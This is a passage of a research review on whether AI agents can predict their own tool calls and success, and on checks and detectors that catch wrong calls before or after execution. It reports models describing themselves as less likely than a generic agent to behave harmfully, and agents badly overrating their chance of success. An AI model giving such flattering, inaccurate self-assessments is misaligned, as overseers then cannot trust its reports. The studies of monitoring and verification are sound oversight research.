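Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well for predicting its behaviour as asking it about itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave. The three frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones.

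In some of the evaluations, models behave so similarly that there is little self-knowledge to find. Models differ a great deal in the two agentic evaluations based on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Even there, the models' item-informed estimates of their own behaviour had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22, compared with 0.24 and 0.21 for other models' answers about themselves. The models saw only the opening of each task, however, so the correlations may be low partly because long conversations are hard to forecast.

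The wording had one consistent effect. Models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. If the shop asks its agent whether it would refund a whole order for one broken lamp, the agent will probably describe itself as careful.

### The next tool call

Predicting the next call in a real conversation is a narrower task, because the model is given the actual history. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to save time. The paper's main model, Qwen3-32B, often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it calls a tool, and then has to wait for the result. The SPORK program tries to start the tool while the model is still reasoning.

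Once the model has produced its first token, SPORK opens a second stream from the same history and adds the start of a tool call, which forces the model to write a call immediately while the main stream continues reasoning. If the forced call's confidence is high enough, SPORK executes it. When the main stream reaches its own call, SPORK compares the two and uses the early result only if the tool and all the arguments match exactly. Otherwise, it discards the early result and runs the main stream's call.

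This early draft named the right tool between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time across five benchmarks. The highest scores are less impressive because the agent had few tools to choose from. It had only one on HotpotQA (99.6%) and two on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions (98.3%). The lowest score, 74.6%, was on τ²-bench, which has 30 tools across two domains.

Arguments were much harder to predict. On GAIA, only 7.6% of the drafts made at the start had exactly the right arguments. The figure rose to 61.0% once the model had done 80% of its reasoning and to 97.5% at the end. The model seems to decide early that it will search, but much later what it will search for. The 97.5% figure is weak evidence of foresight, since by then the model has finished the reasoning behind the call. In the refund case, the amount is what matters, and it would be harder to predict than the tool's name.

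SPORK's confidence score is the lowest probability that the model gives to any token in the tool's name, apart from the opening quotation mark. On GAIA, 88% of the drafts that passed a threshold of 0.90 named the right tool. The score doesn't cover the arguments, so a draft with a high score can still have the wrong ones.

A small change of format can also make the prediction much less accurate. When Bai and colleagues used the native tool-call format of another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the drafts named the right next tool only 4.5% of the time. They tended to name the tool that would complete the task instead.

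Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, trained this ability directly in two models with 4 billion parameters each. The model first completes tasks as an ordinary agent. The training program cuts each session off just before a tool call, adds a fixed piece of text that asks for the next call, and has the same model predict it. The correct answer is whatever call the agent actually made. The reward is

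$$R = R_{\text{name}} \times R_{\text{args}},$$

where $R_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the right tool and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{args}}$ is the average word overlap between predicted and actual arguments. After a short warm-up on examples, training alternates between four updates that reward task success and eight that reward prediction. Because the examples come from the current agent, the targets change as the agent changes.

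The table gives the percentage of calls predicted exactly, including all arguments, averaged over five benchmarks of search and customer service.

| Predictor | Calls by Qwen3-4B | Calls by Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best smaller model of the same family | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| The agent itself, prompted | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| The agent after the warm-up | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| The agent after joint training | 61.2 | 66.3 |

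Task success hardly changed over the joint training, going from 26.6% to 27.7% for the first model and from 49.2% to 50.6% for the second. This depended on the schedule: on the search tasks with Qwen3-4B, average task success was 10.3% when training switched between the two kinds of update at every step, compared with 26.1% for the four-and-eight schedule.

In both studies, the agent predicted its own calls better than a smaller model did. In SPORK's τ²-bench test, Qwen3-32B predicted its own calls exactly 79% of the time, while Qwen3-4B predicted Qwen3-32B's calls exactly 59% of the time. The smaller model may have done worse because it is less capable, so this gap doesn't show that the agent has privileged access to its own behaviour. To show that, the agent would have to beat a model of similar ability trained on records of the agent's calls, as in the two-model design of Binder and colleagues.

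An agent can predict its next call perfectly and still make the wrong call. If our agent predicts a refund of 12000 and then writes 12000, Ji and colleagues' reward function gives it the maximum score, whether or not 12000 is the correct amount. Self-prediction can also improve while task success falls. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on search tasks and tested it on airline customer service, its rate of exact predictions rose from 35.6% to 45.6%, but its task success fell from 21.6% to 17.6%.

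An agent's predicted action can also be better than the one it finally takes. In 11 turns of τ²-bench, Qwen3-32B was forced to draft a tool call but then called no tool, so the drafts were wrong as predictions. Bai and colleagues judged that 9 of the 11 drafts were calls the model should have made. A mismatch between the draft and the final call might therefore be a useful warning, but both teams use it only to decide whether to keep an early result. They also run tools early only if those tools change nothing, so neither system would issue a refund based on a prediction.

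### Estimating the chance of success

A forecast of success predicts whether an agent's work will be correct, rather than which call it will make next. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such forecasts on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to change several files in a real software project and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. They gave the tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and in each case a second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success.

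This second agent estimated the chance of success at different points. Before the task, it could read the project but not run or change anything. During the task, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the work. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change and was either simply asked how likely the change was to be correct or told to look for bugs first.

Kaddour and colleagues used AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well the estimates rank successes above failures. For calibration they used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the estimates into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and averages the gaps between stated and real success rates:

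$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k \rvert,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ estimates, $\bar{p}_k$ is their average and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of those tasks that succeeded. An ECE of 0 is perfect. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which has agents estimate whether a task can be completed at all, uses the same pair of measures.

| Model and real success rate | Type of estimate | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
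|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the task | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | Plain review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | Search for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the task | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Plain review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Search for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the task | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | Plain review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
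| | Search for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. In its reviews, Gemini estimated an average 77% chance of success for work that succeeded 22% of the time. The models were also more likely to overrate failed tasks than to underrate successful ones. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

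For all three models, estimates made before the task ranked outcomes slightly better than plain reviews, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, citing uncertainty about the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the code, it estimated 82%, but the code failed.

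The differences are not statistically significant, though. Claude's AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.78 beforehand and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. All three models differ in this direction, but that is weak support, since it would happen by chance one time in eight.

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs gave the lowest calibration error of the three methods in the table. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the error fell because the estimates dropped almost equally on successful tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12), which moved them closer to the real success rate without separating the two groups. Kaddour and colleagues got a far lower ECE, 0.01, by using a fitted curve to convert the probabilities stated in the plain reviews into realistic ones. Such a curve normally preserves the ranking of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates would be accurate on average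 but still of little use for choosing which work to reject.

The search for bugs may have been more informative for Gemini and Claude. Their estimates of success fell by 18 and 16 points on failed tasks but by only 5 and 8 on successful ones, though neither difference is significant with 100 tasks. In one example, a one-line change to a library catalogue failed. A plain reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer that looked for problems gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would drop the new field.

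Estimates made during the work show that calibration can improve while discrimination does not. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 67% to 47% and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19, lower than in the search for bugs. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points, as the model had lowered its estimates both for tasks that succeeded and for tasks that failed. Claude's average estimate fell further, from 58% to 17%, and fell more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed.

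All of this evidence comes from programming, and the reviews took place after the agent had finished a change but while others could still reject it. The equivalent point for the refund agent is after it has drafted the call and before the payment system receives it. If its estimates are like those in the programming tasks, a rule that blocks refunds with a stated chance of success below 50% would let most of the wrong ones through.

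### Training the forecast

The agents in that study had no training in forecasting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give, with every action, the probability that the whole task will succeed. The reward for a stated probability $c$ is $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward is

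$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. The model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded sessions in three environments from earlier tests of world models: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (shopping). The table gives the AUROC on new sessions.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, adjusted for both |
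|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The scores in the second column may overstate the trained model's skill. A simple formula based only on how many steps the agent has taken and how much it has written (third column) predicts success better than the trained model in two of the three environments. An agent still running after many steps is often stuck, so a forecast can score well by tracking the length of the session. The last column removes that effect, and some skill remains.

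Hathidara then trained the model while it acted in ALFWorld. This reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success. Over the first three steps of each task, when length is almost no help in predicting success, the AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a model trained just to state its confidence in the right format. As in the programming study, calibration was easier to improve than discrimination.

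An agent's network may contain the information needed to predict success even when the agent's stated probability does not reflect it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares predictors that read an agent's internal activations with predictors that use only its output token probabilities. A predictor based on activations had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and environment. But such a predictor needs access to the network's internals and must be trained separately on past successes and failures, so it is closer to an outside monitor than to an agent that can say how it is doing.

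Hathidara also separated two skills that an overall AUROC combines: identifying which tasks the agent will fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The trained model could identify those tasks from its first step. Telling attempts apart was harder, though the model showed some sign of this skill early in TextWorld sessions. For the shop, the first skill would help send difficult complaints to a person before the agent starts. But the agent usually gets an easy task like refunding a broken lamp right, and only the second skill would distinguish the attempt that writes 12000 from the one that writes 4500.

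## Can predictions catch a wrong call before it runs?

Guo and colleagues trained a model to tell good attempts at a single tool call from bad ones. With their method, dynamics modelling (DyMo), the model that writes the call can draft several versions, predict the result of each and choose one before running any of them.

### How DyMo trains the predictor

Guo and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each BFCL prompt contains one request and a list of tools. The model must write the correct call, or no call if none of the tools fits.

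Training starts with recorded examples. Some contain a request $x$ and a correct call $y$, while others add the result $z$ and may contain a bad call. Each kind has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{result}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x_i, y_i).$$

Training lowers both losses by making the recorded text more probable. The result loss treats the call as part of the prompt, so the model can learn what happens after a failed call without learning to write that call. In one pair of examples, a request for a seven-day humidity forecast succeeds, while the same call with −7 days returns an error because the number must be positive. The results come from logs of earlier runs on the benchmark, and the pass or error marker at the start of each result matches how BFCL graded the call.

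Reinforcement learning follows. For each request, the model writes two calls, $\hat{y}^1$ and $\hat{y}^2$, and the benchmark runs both. A call that passes earns a reward of 1, and a call that fails earns 0. The loss for writing calls is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_i \left(\tilde{r}_i^1 - \tilde{r}_i^2\right)\left[\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i^1 \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i^2 \mid x_i)\right],$$

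where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this stage. If one call passes and the other fails, the update makes the passing call more likely and the failing one less likely. In the same step, the model also learns to predict the real results of both calls. It therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes as well as on those in old logs.

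A model that learned to predict results only during reinforcement learning was still worse at it after 600 steps than a model that had only had supervised training on the logs.

Learning to predict results also improved the model's tool calls. In the supervised stage, it raised the success rate from 66.5% to 73.9%, mostly because the model made fewer calls when no tool fitted the request. Adding the prediction loss to reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 82.0% to 86.7%.

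### How often the predictions were right

Guo and colleagues tested the predictor after supervised training. The table gives the percentage of all calls in each group.

| | Predicted error | Predicted pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 25.40 | 3.56 | 28.96 |
| Real pass | 2.82 | 68.22 | 71.04 |
| Total | 28.22 | 71.78 | 100 |

The original table labels the two classes only "positive" and "negative". Positives make up 29% of the cases, and the model's success rate on the benchmark was 72.77%, so the positives must be errors. On that reading, the predictor has a recall of 87.71%, a precision of 90.00% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. If software ran only the calls predicted to succeed, the share of wrong calls would fall from 29% to 5%.

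Guo and colleagues contrast the predictor's accuracy of 93.62% with the success rate of 72.77% and conclude that the model judges calls better than it writes them. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because a predictor that always answered "pass" would be right 71% of the time. The recall and false-alarm rate are better evidence that the model can recognise most wrong calls.

This was a favourable test, though, because the prediction is in effect of BFCL's grade, and BFCL's designers know the right answer to each request. A payment system has no such answers to check against, so a model trained on its logs would learn to predict a pass for our refund of 12000. To train a predictor that catches this mistake, the shop would need people to label past refunds as right or wrong.

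The test also closely matches the training data. The logs come from the same benchmark and may include other attempts at the same requests. For reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues trained on 80% of the benchmark's prompts and tested on the other 20%. Finally, every task is a single exchange, so the prompt contains nearly everything that determines whether a call is right. A real refund often depends on information that isn't in the prompt.

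### Choosing among several drafts

The predictor's main use in DyMo is self-verification sampling. For one request, the model draws $k$ calls at random from its own distribution and estimates the probability that each will pass. It then submits the call with the highest estimate:

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j} \; \pi_\theta(z_{\text{pass}} \mid x, \hat{y}_j).$$

This requires only the probability of the pass marker, so the model doesn't have to write out the predicted results. Only the chosen call reaches the real tool.

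The table gives percentage success rates for the model after both stages of training. The first row is a baseline in which the model writes the most probable token at every step and checks nothing.

| Method | All 683 prompts | Specific call needed (457) | No call needed (206) | Any relevant call needed (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable tokens | 86.7 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 75.0 |
| 1 random draft | 84.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
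| Best of 2 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Best of 4 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 91.8 |
| Best of 16 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 93.3 |
| Best of 64 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 95.0 |

Going from one draft to 64 raised success by about four points, mostly within the first four drafts. Guo and colleagues also report an average that weights the three categories equally, which rises from 85.8% to 90.7%. But this average gives the 20 prompts in the last column as much influence as the 457 in the largest category.

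A single random draft is also a weak baseline. The model got 86.7% right by writing its most probable tokens, and using 64 drafts and 64 predictions raised that by less than two percentage points. On requests that needed no call, using the drafts and predictions did slightly worse than writing the most probable tokens.

Self-verification had a larger effect on consistency, which Guo and colleagues measured as the share of requests on which every one of several trials succeeds. Over 32 trials, random drafts succeeded every time on 67% of requests, compared with 78% when the model chose between two drafts in each trial. Over eight trials, choosing among eight drafts raised the share from 76% to 86%. Part of the improvement probably comes from reducing randomness, because picking the highest-scoring draft will often produce the same call each time. Always writing the most probable token removes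 the randomness altogether, so the success rate with that method should stay near 87% however many trials there are.

### Refusing when every draft looks bad

Basic self-verification sampling always submits a call, even if the model predicts that every draft will fail. Guo and colleagues therefore tested a version that refuses the request unless at least one draft has more than a 92% predicted chance of passing. They chose this threshold after trying values between 50% and 99%. The model refused 23.8% of requests when it wrote one draft and 13.3% when it wrote 64. In both cases, about 94.5% of the calls it submitted were correct.

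With 64 drafts per request and no refusals, about 88 of 100 requests end in a correct call and 12 in a wrong one. With refusals, about 82 end in a correct call and 5 in a wrong one, and the model declines the other 13. Refusing thus prevents six or seven wrong calls and loses about as many correct ones. That could be a good trade for the shop, since a person can handle a refused request but may be unable to recover a wrong payment.

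By the same rough arithmetic, the check misses about 40% of the wrong calls left after selection among 64 drafts. With one draft it misses about 27%, and in the earlier test of the supervised model it missed 12%. Reinforcement learning may have changed the kinds of mistakes the model makes. But the increase from 27% to 40% is also what one would expect from choosing the best-looking draft.

### Why the best-looking call can be wrong

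In this invented example, our agent drafts the lamp refund many times. It writes 4500 in 70% of the drafts, 45000 in 25% and 12000 in 5%. The predictor gives 4500 a 90% chance of passing and 45000 a 10% chance, but it gives 12000 a 95% chance because that number matches the order total. If anything above 50% counts as a predicted pass, the predictor is correct for 95% of the drafts. The table shows which refund the agent would submit.

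| Drafts | 4500 (correct) | 45000 (returns an error) | 12000 (silent failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 96.2% |

With two drafts, selection helps because the predictor identifies 45000 as a mistake. But the chance that 12000 appears at least once in $k$ drafts is $1 - 0.95^k$, which grows with $k$, and the predictor ranks 12000 highest whenever it appears. With 64 drafts, the shop almost always refunds the wrong amount. These errors are also harder to notice, whereas most of the original errors would have produced an error message.

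More drafts give the predictor more chances to find a correct call, but also more chances to find a wrong call that it overrates. The example is extreme because the predictor rates one mistake above the correct answer. It may not do this on other requests, so average success over many requests can level off instead of falling sharply. DyMo's results fit this pattern. On prompts that needed a specific call, success peaked at 88.0% with 16 drafts and was 87.8% with 64, although that difference is about one prompt.

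*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simpler case in which a checker just accepts or rejects each draft. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a correct draft and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted draft is then correct with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Drawing more drafts makes it more likely that the checker accepts one, but does not change this ratio. With few drafts, the checker does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong draft, but as the number of drafts grows, the success rate levels off, and it does so at a lower rate on harder requests. For example, if $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, an accepted draft is correct 98% of the time when the agent gets 70% of its drafts right, but only 49% of the time when it gets 5% right.

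Mathematics problems show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that wrongly accepted answers are more common on problems where a model needs many attempts to get an answer accepted. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 20.9% of school mathematics problems correctly with one attempt. Choosing among 32 answers with a perfect checker raised this to 77.2%. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped and to 28.7% when 30% were. Taking the most common answer, which requires no checker, gave 45.5%, so using a poor checker can be worse than using none.

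DyMo's accuracy stayed fairly steady as the number of drafts grew, so its predictor probably has few blind spots on BFCL. It may have more on a shop's requests. The same network also writes and judges the drafts, which could make it more likely to approve its own mistakes.

### Warning signs in the network

Some warning signs are available before the model has written any part of the call. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for one in the hidden state, the list of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. For each tool, they took two or three requests that need it and averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They call this average a tool vector. When a new request with hidden state $h$ arrives, they calculate

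$$g = \cos(h, v_{(1)}) - \cos(h, v_{(2)}),$$

where $v_{(1)}$ and $v_{(2)}$ are the two closest tool vectors. A small gap $g$ means that the request is about equally close to two tools, such as one that refunds an order and one that cancels it.

Wu and colleagues used BFCL to test whether a small gap predicts a wrong choice of tool. They compared the gap with three signals based on the model's output probabilities. The first compares the probabilities of the two leading tools' first tokens, the second compares the probabilities of complete tool names, and the third is the probability of the name the model wrote. The table gives the AUROC for each.

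| Model | Calls (errors) | Tool-vector gap | First tokens | Name as written | Complete names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 495 (20) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 496 (13) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 455 (61) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 469 (16) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The gap predicted errors better than the first-token signal on three models, but comparing complete names worked about as well. The hidden state thus added little information about errors beyond what the output probabilities could provide. The gap's main advantage is speed. Calculating it takes less than a tenth of a millisecond after the model has processed the prompt, while scoring every tool's name takes between 138 and 446 milliseconds.

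All of these scores are uncertain because each model made so few errors. The 95% interval for the gap's score on Gemma 3 12B, for example, runs from 0.64 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues therefore didn't set a threshold for blocking calls, but they calculated how many errors different thresholds would have caught. Withholding the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught between 43% and 75% of the errors, depending on the model. For Gemma 3 4B, that means stopping about 150 calls, only 15 of them wrong.

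A small gap may also indicate only that a request is ambiguous, not that the model is about to make a mistake. A separate program that converted only the text of the request into a vector identified the required tool about as well as the hidden state did. The tool vectors also don't reliably correct calls. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, replacing the agent's choice of tool with the one nearest to its hidden state changed task success by between −30 and +5 points across five models, but no difference was statistically significant.

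In our refund example, the gap can't catch a wrong amount because the software calculates it before the model writes the amount. Drafts of 4500 and 12000 get the same score. The probability of the tool's name also leaves out the amount.

Other detectors can take the arguments into account. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained one that uses the network's hidden states as it writes the call. They report up to 86.4% accuracy, with particularly good results on wrong parameters and unsuitable tools, but accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many calls were wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that detectors based on a network's middle layers can recognise kinds of error absent from their training data. This is useful because a shop can't collect examples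 of every mistake in advance.

Even a good detector's warning doesn't identify which failure occurred or what the agent should do instead, as *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out. All the hidden-state methods also require access to the network's internals, which sellers of proprietary models rarely give their customers.

### Checks without a language model

An ordinary program can also inspect a call before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such static checks on shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The checker tests whether the command has valid syntax, whether the program it names exists and whether that program's help text lists every option used. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the checker has stored the list of options.

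Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a collection written by people. He also altered valid commands to create 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally among bad syntax, nonexistent programs, invalid long options, and invalid short options.

| Checks | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

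The recall figures are less impressive than they seem because Althoubi confirmed that the altered commands were invalid using the same syntax checker and program lookup that the static check uses. The check was therefore bound to catch all the errors confirmed this way, which make up half of the benchmark by design. It caught 91.6% of the invalid options, missing errors mainly where it couldn't extract a list of options from a program's help text.

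The false alarms are more informative, because they involve real commands. All 198 came from valid options that the check had failed to find in the help text. Options written as a single dash followed by several letters, which are ambiguous, caused 30% of them. Ignoring such options reduced the false-alarm rate to 7%. This could not lower recall in the test, because none of the invalid commands contained that kind of option, but real mistakes might involve such options, and the check would then miss them.

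Invalid commands also make up 80% of the benchmark, far more than they would in most real work, and this helps give the full check a precision of 97.5%. If only 10% of an agent's commands were invalid, precision would fall to about 52% at the same recall and false-alarm rate. Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check and only warning about unknown options. He also ran the check on 42 commands from a Claude model, but all were valid, so its recall on real agent mistakes remains unknown.

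### Actions that a program can check

A static check works only if the action contains something to check. Althoubi showed this with 640 edits to Python files. For each one, he specified what the file should look like afterwards, then wrote the edit in different formats and sometimes changed the file before applying it. This imitates a common problem in which a file changes after an agent reads it but before the edit arrives.

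An edit such as "replace lines 40 to 52" doesn't include the code the agent expects to replace. If someone has added a line above those lines, the edit overwrites the wrong code and reports success. A search-and-replace edit quotes the old code, so if that code is no longer there, the edit fails with an error the agent can read. The table shows what happened when the file had changed.

| Edit format | Correct edits | Silent failures |
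|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact match | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Search and replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes the surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0.0% |
| Line numbers | 0.0% | 99.1% |

One format finds a function by its name and replaces the whole function. It changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file was unchanged, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

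Approximate matching seems a good compromise for single-part edits, but when an edit has several parts, each part quotes less code, and silent failures rise from 2.3% to 39%. Althoubi therefore built a stricter program that requires at least two quoted lines and a unique match. If it finds no exact match, it accepts an approximate one only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20. Otherwise, it refuses the edit. The stricter program failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but on changed files it completed only 51% of single-part edits, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

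The shop could apply the same idea to refunds. If a call contains only an order number and an amount of 12000, a program has little to compare the amount with. If the call also had to name the item, the program could look up the lamp's price and reject 12000. The program would still miss the error if the agent mistakenly named all three items, because the amount would then match them. As Althoubi notes, static checks can show that an action is valid and unambiguous, but not whether it was the right thing to do.

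### Matching the check to the mistake

The table applies the main checks to four mistakes the refund agent could make. The entries are inferences from how each check works, because none of these studies tested refunds of this kind.

| Mistake | Pass-or-error predictor | Tool-vector gap | Static check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the order instead of refunding the lamp | Possible, with labelled examples | Possible, if the request is close to both tools | Unlikely, because the call is valid |
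| Refunds 45000 | Likely, if the history shows what the customer paid | No | Yes, if it looks up the remaining charge |
| Refunds 12000 | Only if its training labels mark such refunds as wrong | No | Only if the call names the item |
| Refunds 4500 after a colleague has already done so | Only if the history mentions the earlier refund | No | Only if it looks up past refunds |

Combining checks helps most when they miss different mistakes. Static checks take almost no compute, so the shop could run them on every call and use a predictor on the calls that pass. But if the checks have no item names or labelled refunds to work from, adding more of them would do little to stop the refund of 12000. The shop must also decide how to act on a risk score. It could block calls that score above a set threshold, as *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) does for actions that change a computer's state.

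## Do agents notice errors once the result comes back?

Checks before execution miss some wrong calls, but the tool's response gives the agent another chance to find them. If the agent has recorded what it expects, software can compare that expectation $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ with the observation $o_{t+1}$ and raise an alarm when they differ too much:

$$d(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) > \epsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures the difference and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference to tolerate. An unexpected reference number on a refund receipt shouldn't trigger the alarm, but an unexpected amount should.

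A mismatch between the predicted and actual results can mean that the call was wrong, that the tool malfunctioned or that the prediction was poor. Poor predictions alone can cause many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong and all of them produce a mismatch, but the predictor also mispredicts the results of 20% of the correct calls. Then 280 calls produce a mismatch, and only about 36% of those calls are wrong.

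The timing of the prediction matters too. If our refund agent makes its forecast after drafting the refund of 12000, the response will match the forecast and the comparison won't reveal the silent failure. If the agent instead records, before drafting the call, that the customer should get €45 back, the mismatch will reveal the failure, but only after the money has left the shop's account.

### Checking each screen before acting

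*PreAct* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate phones, desktops and websites by tapping and typing. When an agent first completes a task, PreAct turns the session into a small program. Each state in the program has a test of what should be on the screen, and each transition between states has an action such as a tap. When a similar task comes up, PreAct runs the program without calling a language model at every step, which makes it 8.5 to 13 times faster. It tests the screen before each action. If a test fails, perhaps because an unexpected dialog has opened, the full agent takes over and finishes the task, and PreAct makes a new program from that session.

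Because each test checks for one element instead of predicting the whole screen, many harmless changes don't set it off. But it can also miss errors. In a stored program that adds a contact to an address book, the test after typing the first name checks only for the "Last name" field, which would normally be on the screen whether or not the first name had been entered. Li describes this kind of failure, in which a program runs to its last step but the name never reaches its field.

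PreAct therefore also tests each new program before storing it. It resets the environment, runs the program from the start and keeps it only if the benchmark's evaluator confirms that the task is complete. Across a phone, a desktop and a web benchmark, agents repeating their work completed 1.75 to 2.6 more tasks per benchmark with this test than without it. Without the test, performance fell as faulty programs accumulated. The shop can't reset a live payment system, so it would have to test refund programs on a copy, with some independent way to tell whether each refund was right.

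### Learning from a mismatch

PreAct responds to a mismatch by handing control back to the agent. *EvoBelief* also tries to learn why the prediction was wrong. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the system stores what it learns as written rules. Before acting, it predicts the outcome of each candidate action. It then compares the real outcome with the prediction, and a mismatch leads it to propose one or more hypotheses of the form

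$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y,$$

meaning that if condition $C$ holds, action $A$ will have the observable result $Y$.

The system can't use the surprise that prompted a hypothesis to confirm it. A hypothesis becomes a rule, and can change a prediction or a plan, only after enough support from separate tasks, objects and tests. This evidence can come from ordinary work or from experiments the system runs to gather it. If a counterexample appears, the system narrows the rule, and suspends it if too little evidence remains.

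In one task from the household benchmark ALFWorld, the agent is holding a mug across the kitchen from the fridge and has to cool it. A version of *EvoBelief* without learned rules predicts that the mug will become cool, tries to cool it from where it stands and gets the response "Nothing happens." This version has no way to learn from its wrong prediction, and it never recovers before reaching the limit of 50 decisions. The full system also makes predictions, but it can learn from the wrong ones. It has already learned from bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, so it goes there first and finishes in ten decisions.

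The table compares task success for the two versions on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The last two columns show results when the agent also had a memory of past actions and their effects.

| Benchmark and model | No rules | *EvoBelief* | No rules, with memory | *EvoBelief*, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% | 57.5% | 68.7% |
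| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 72.2% |

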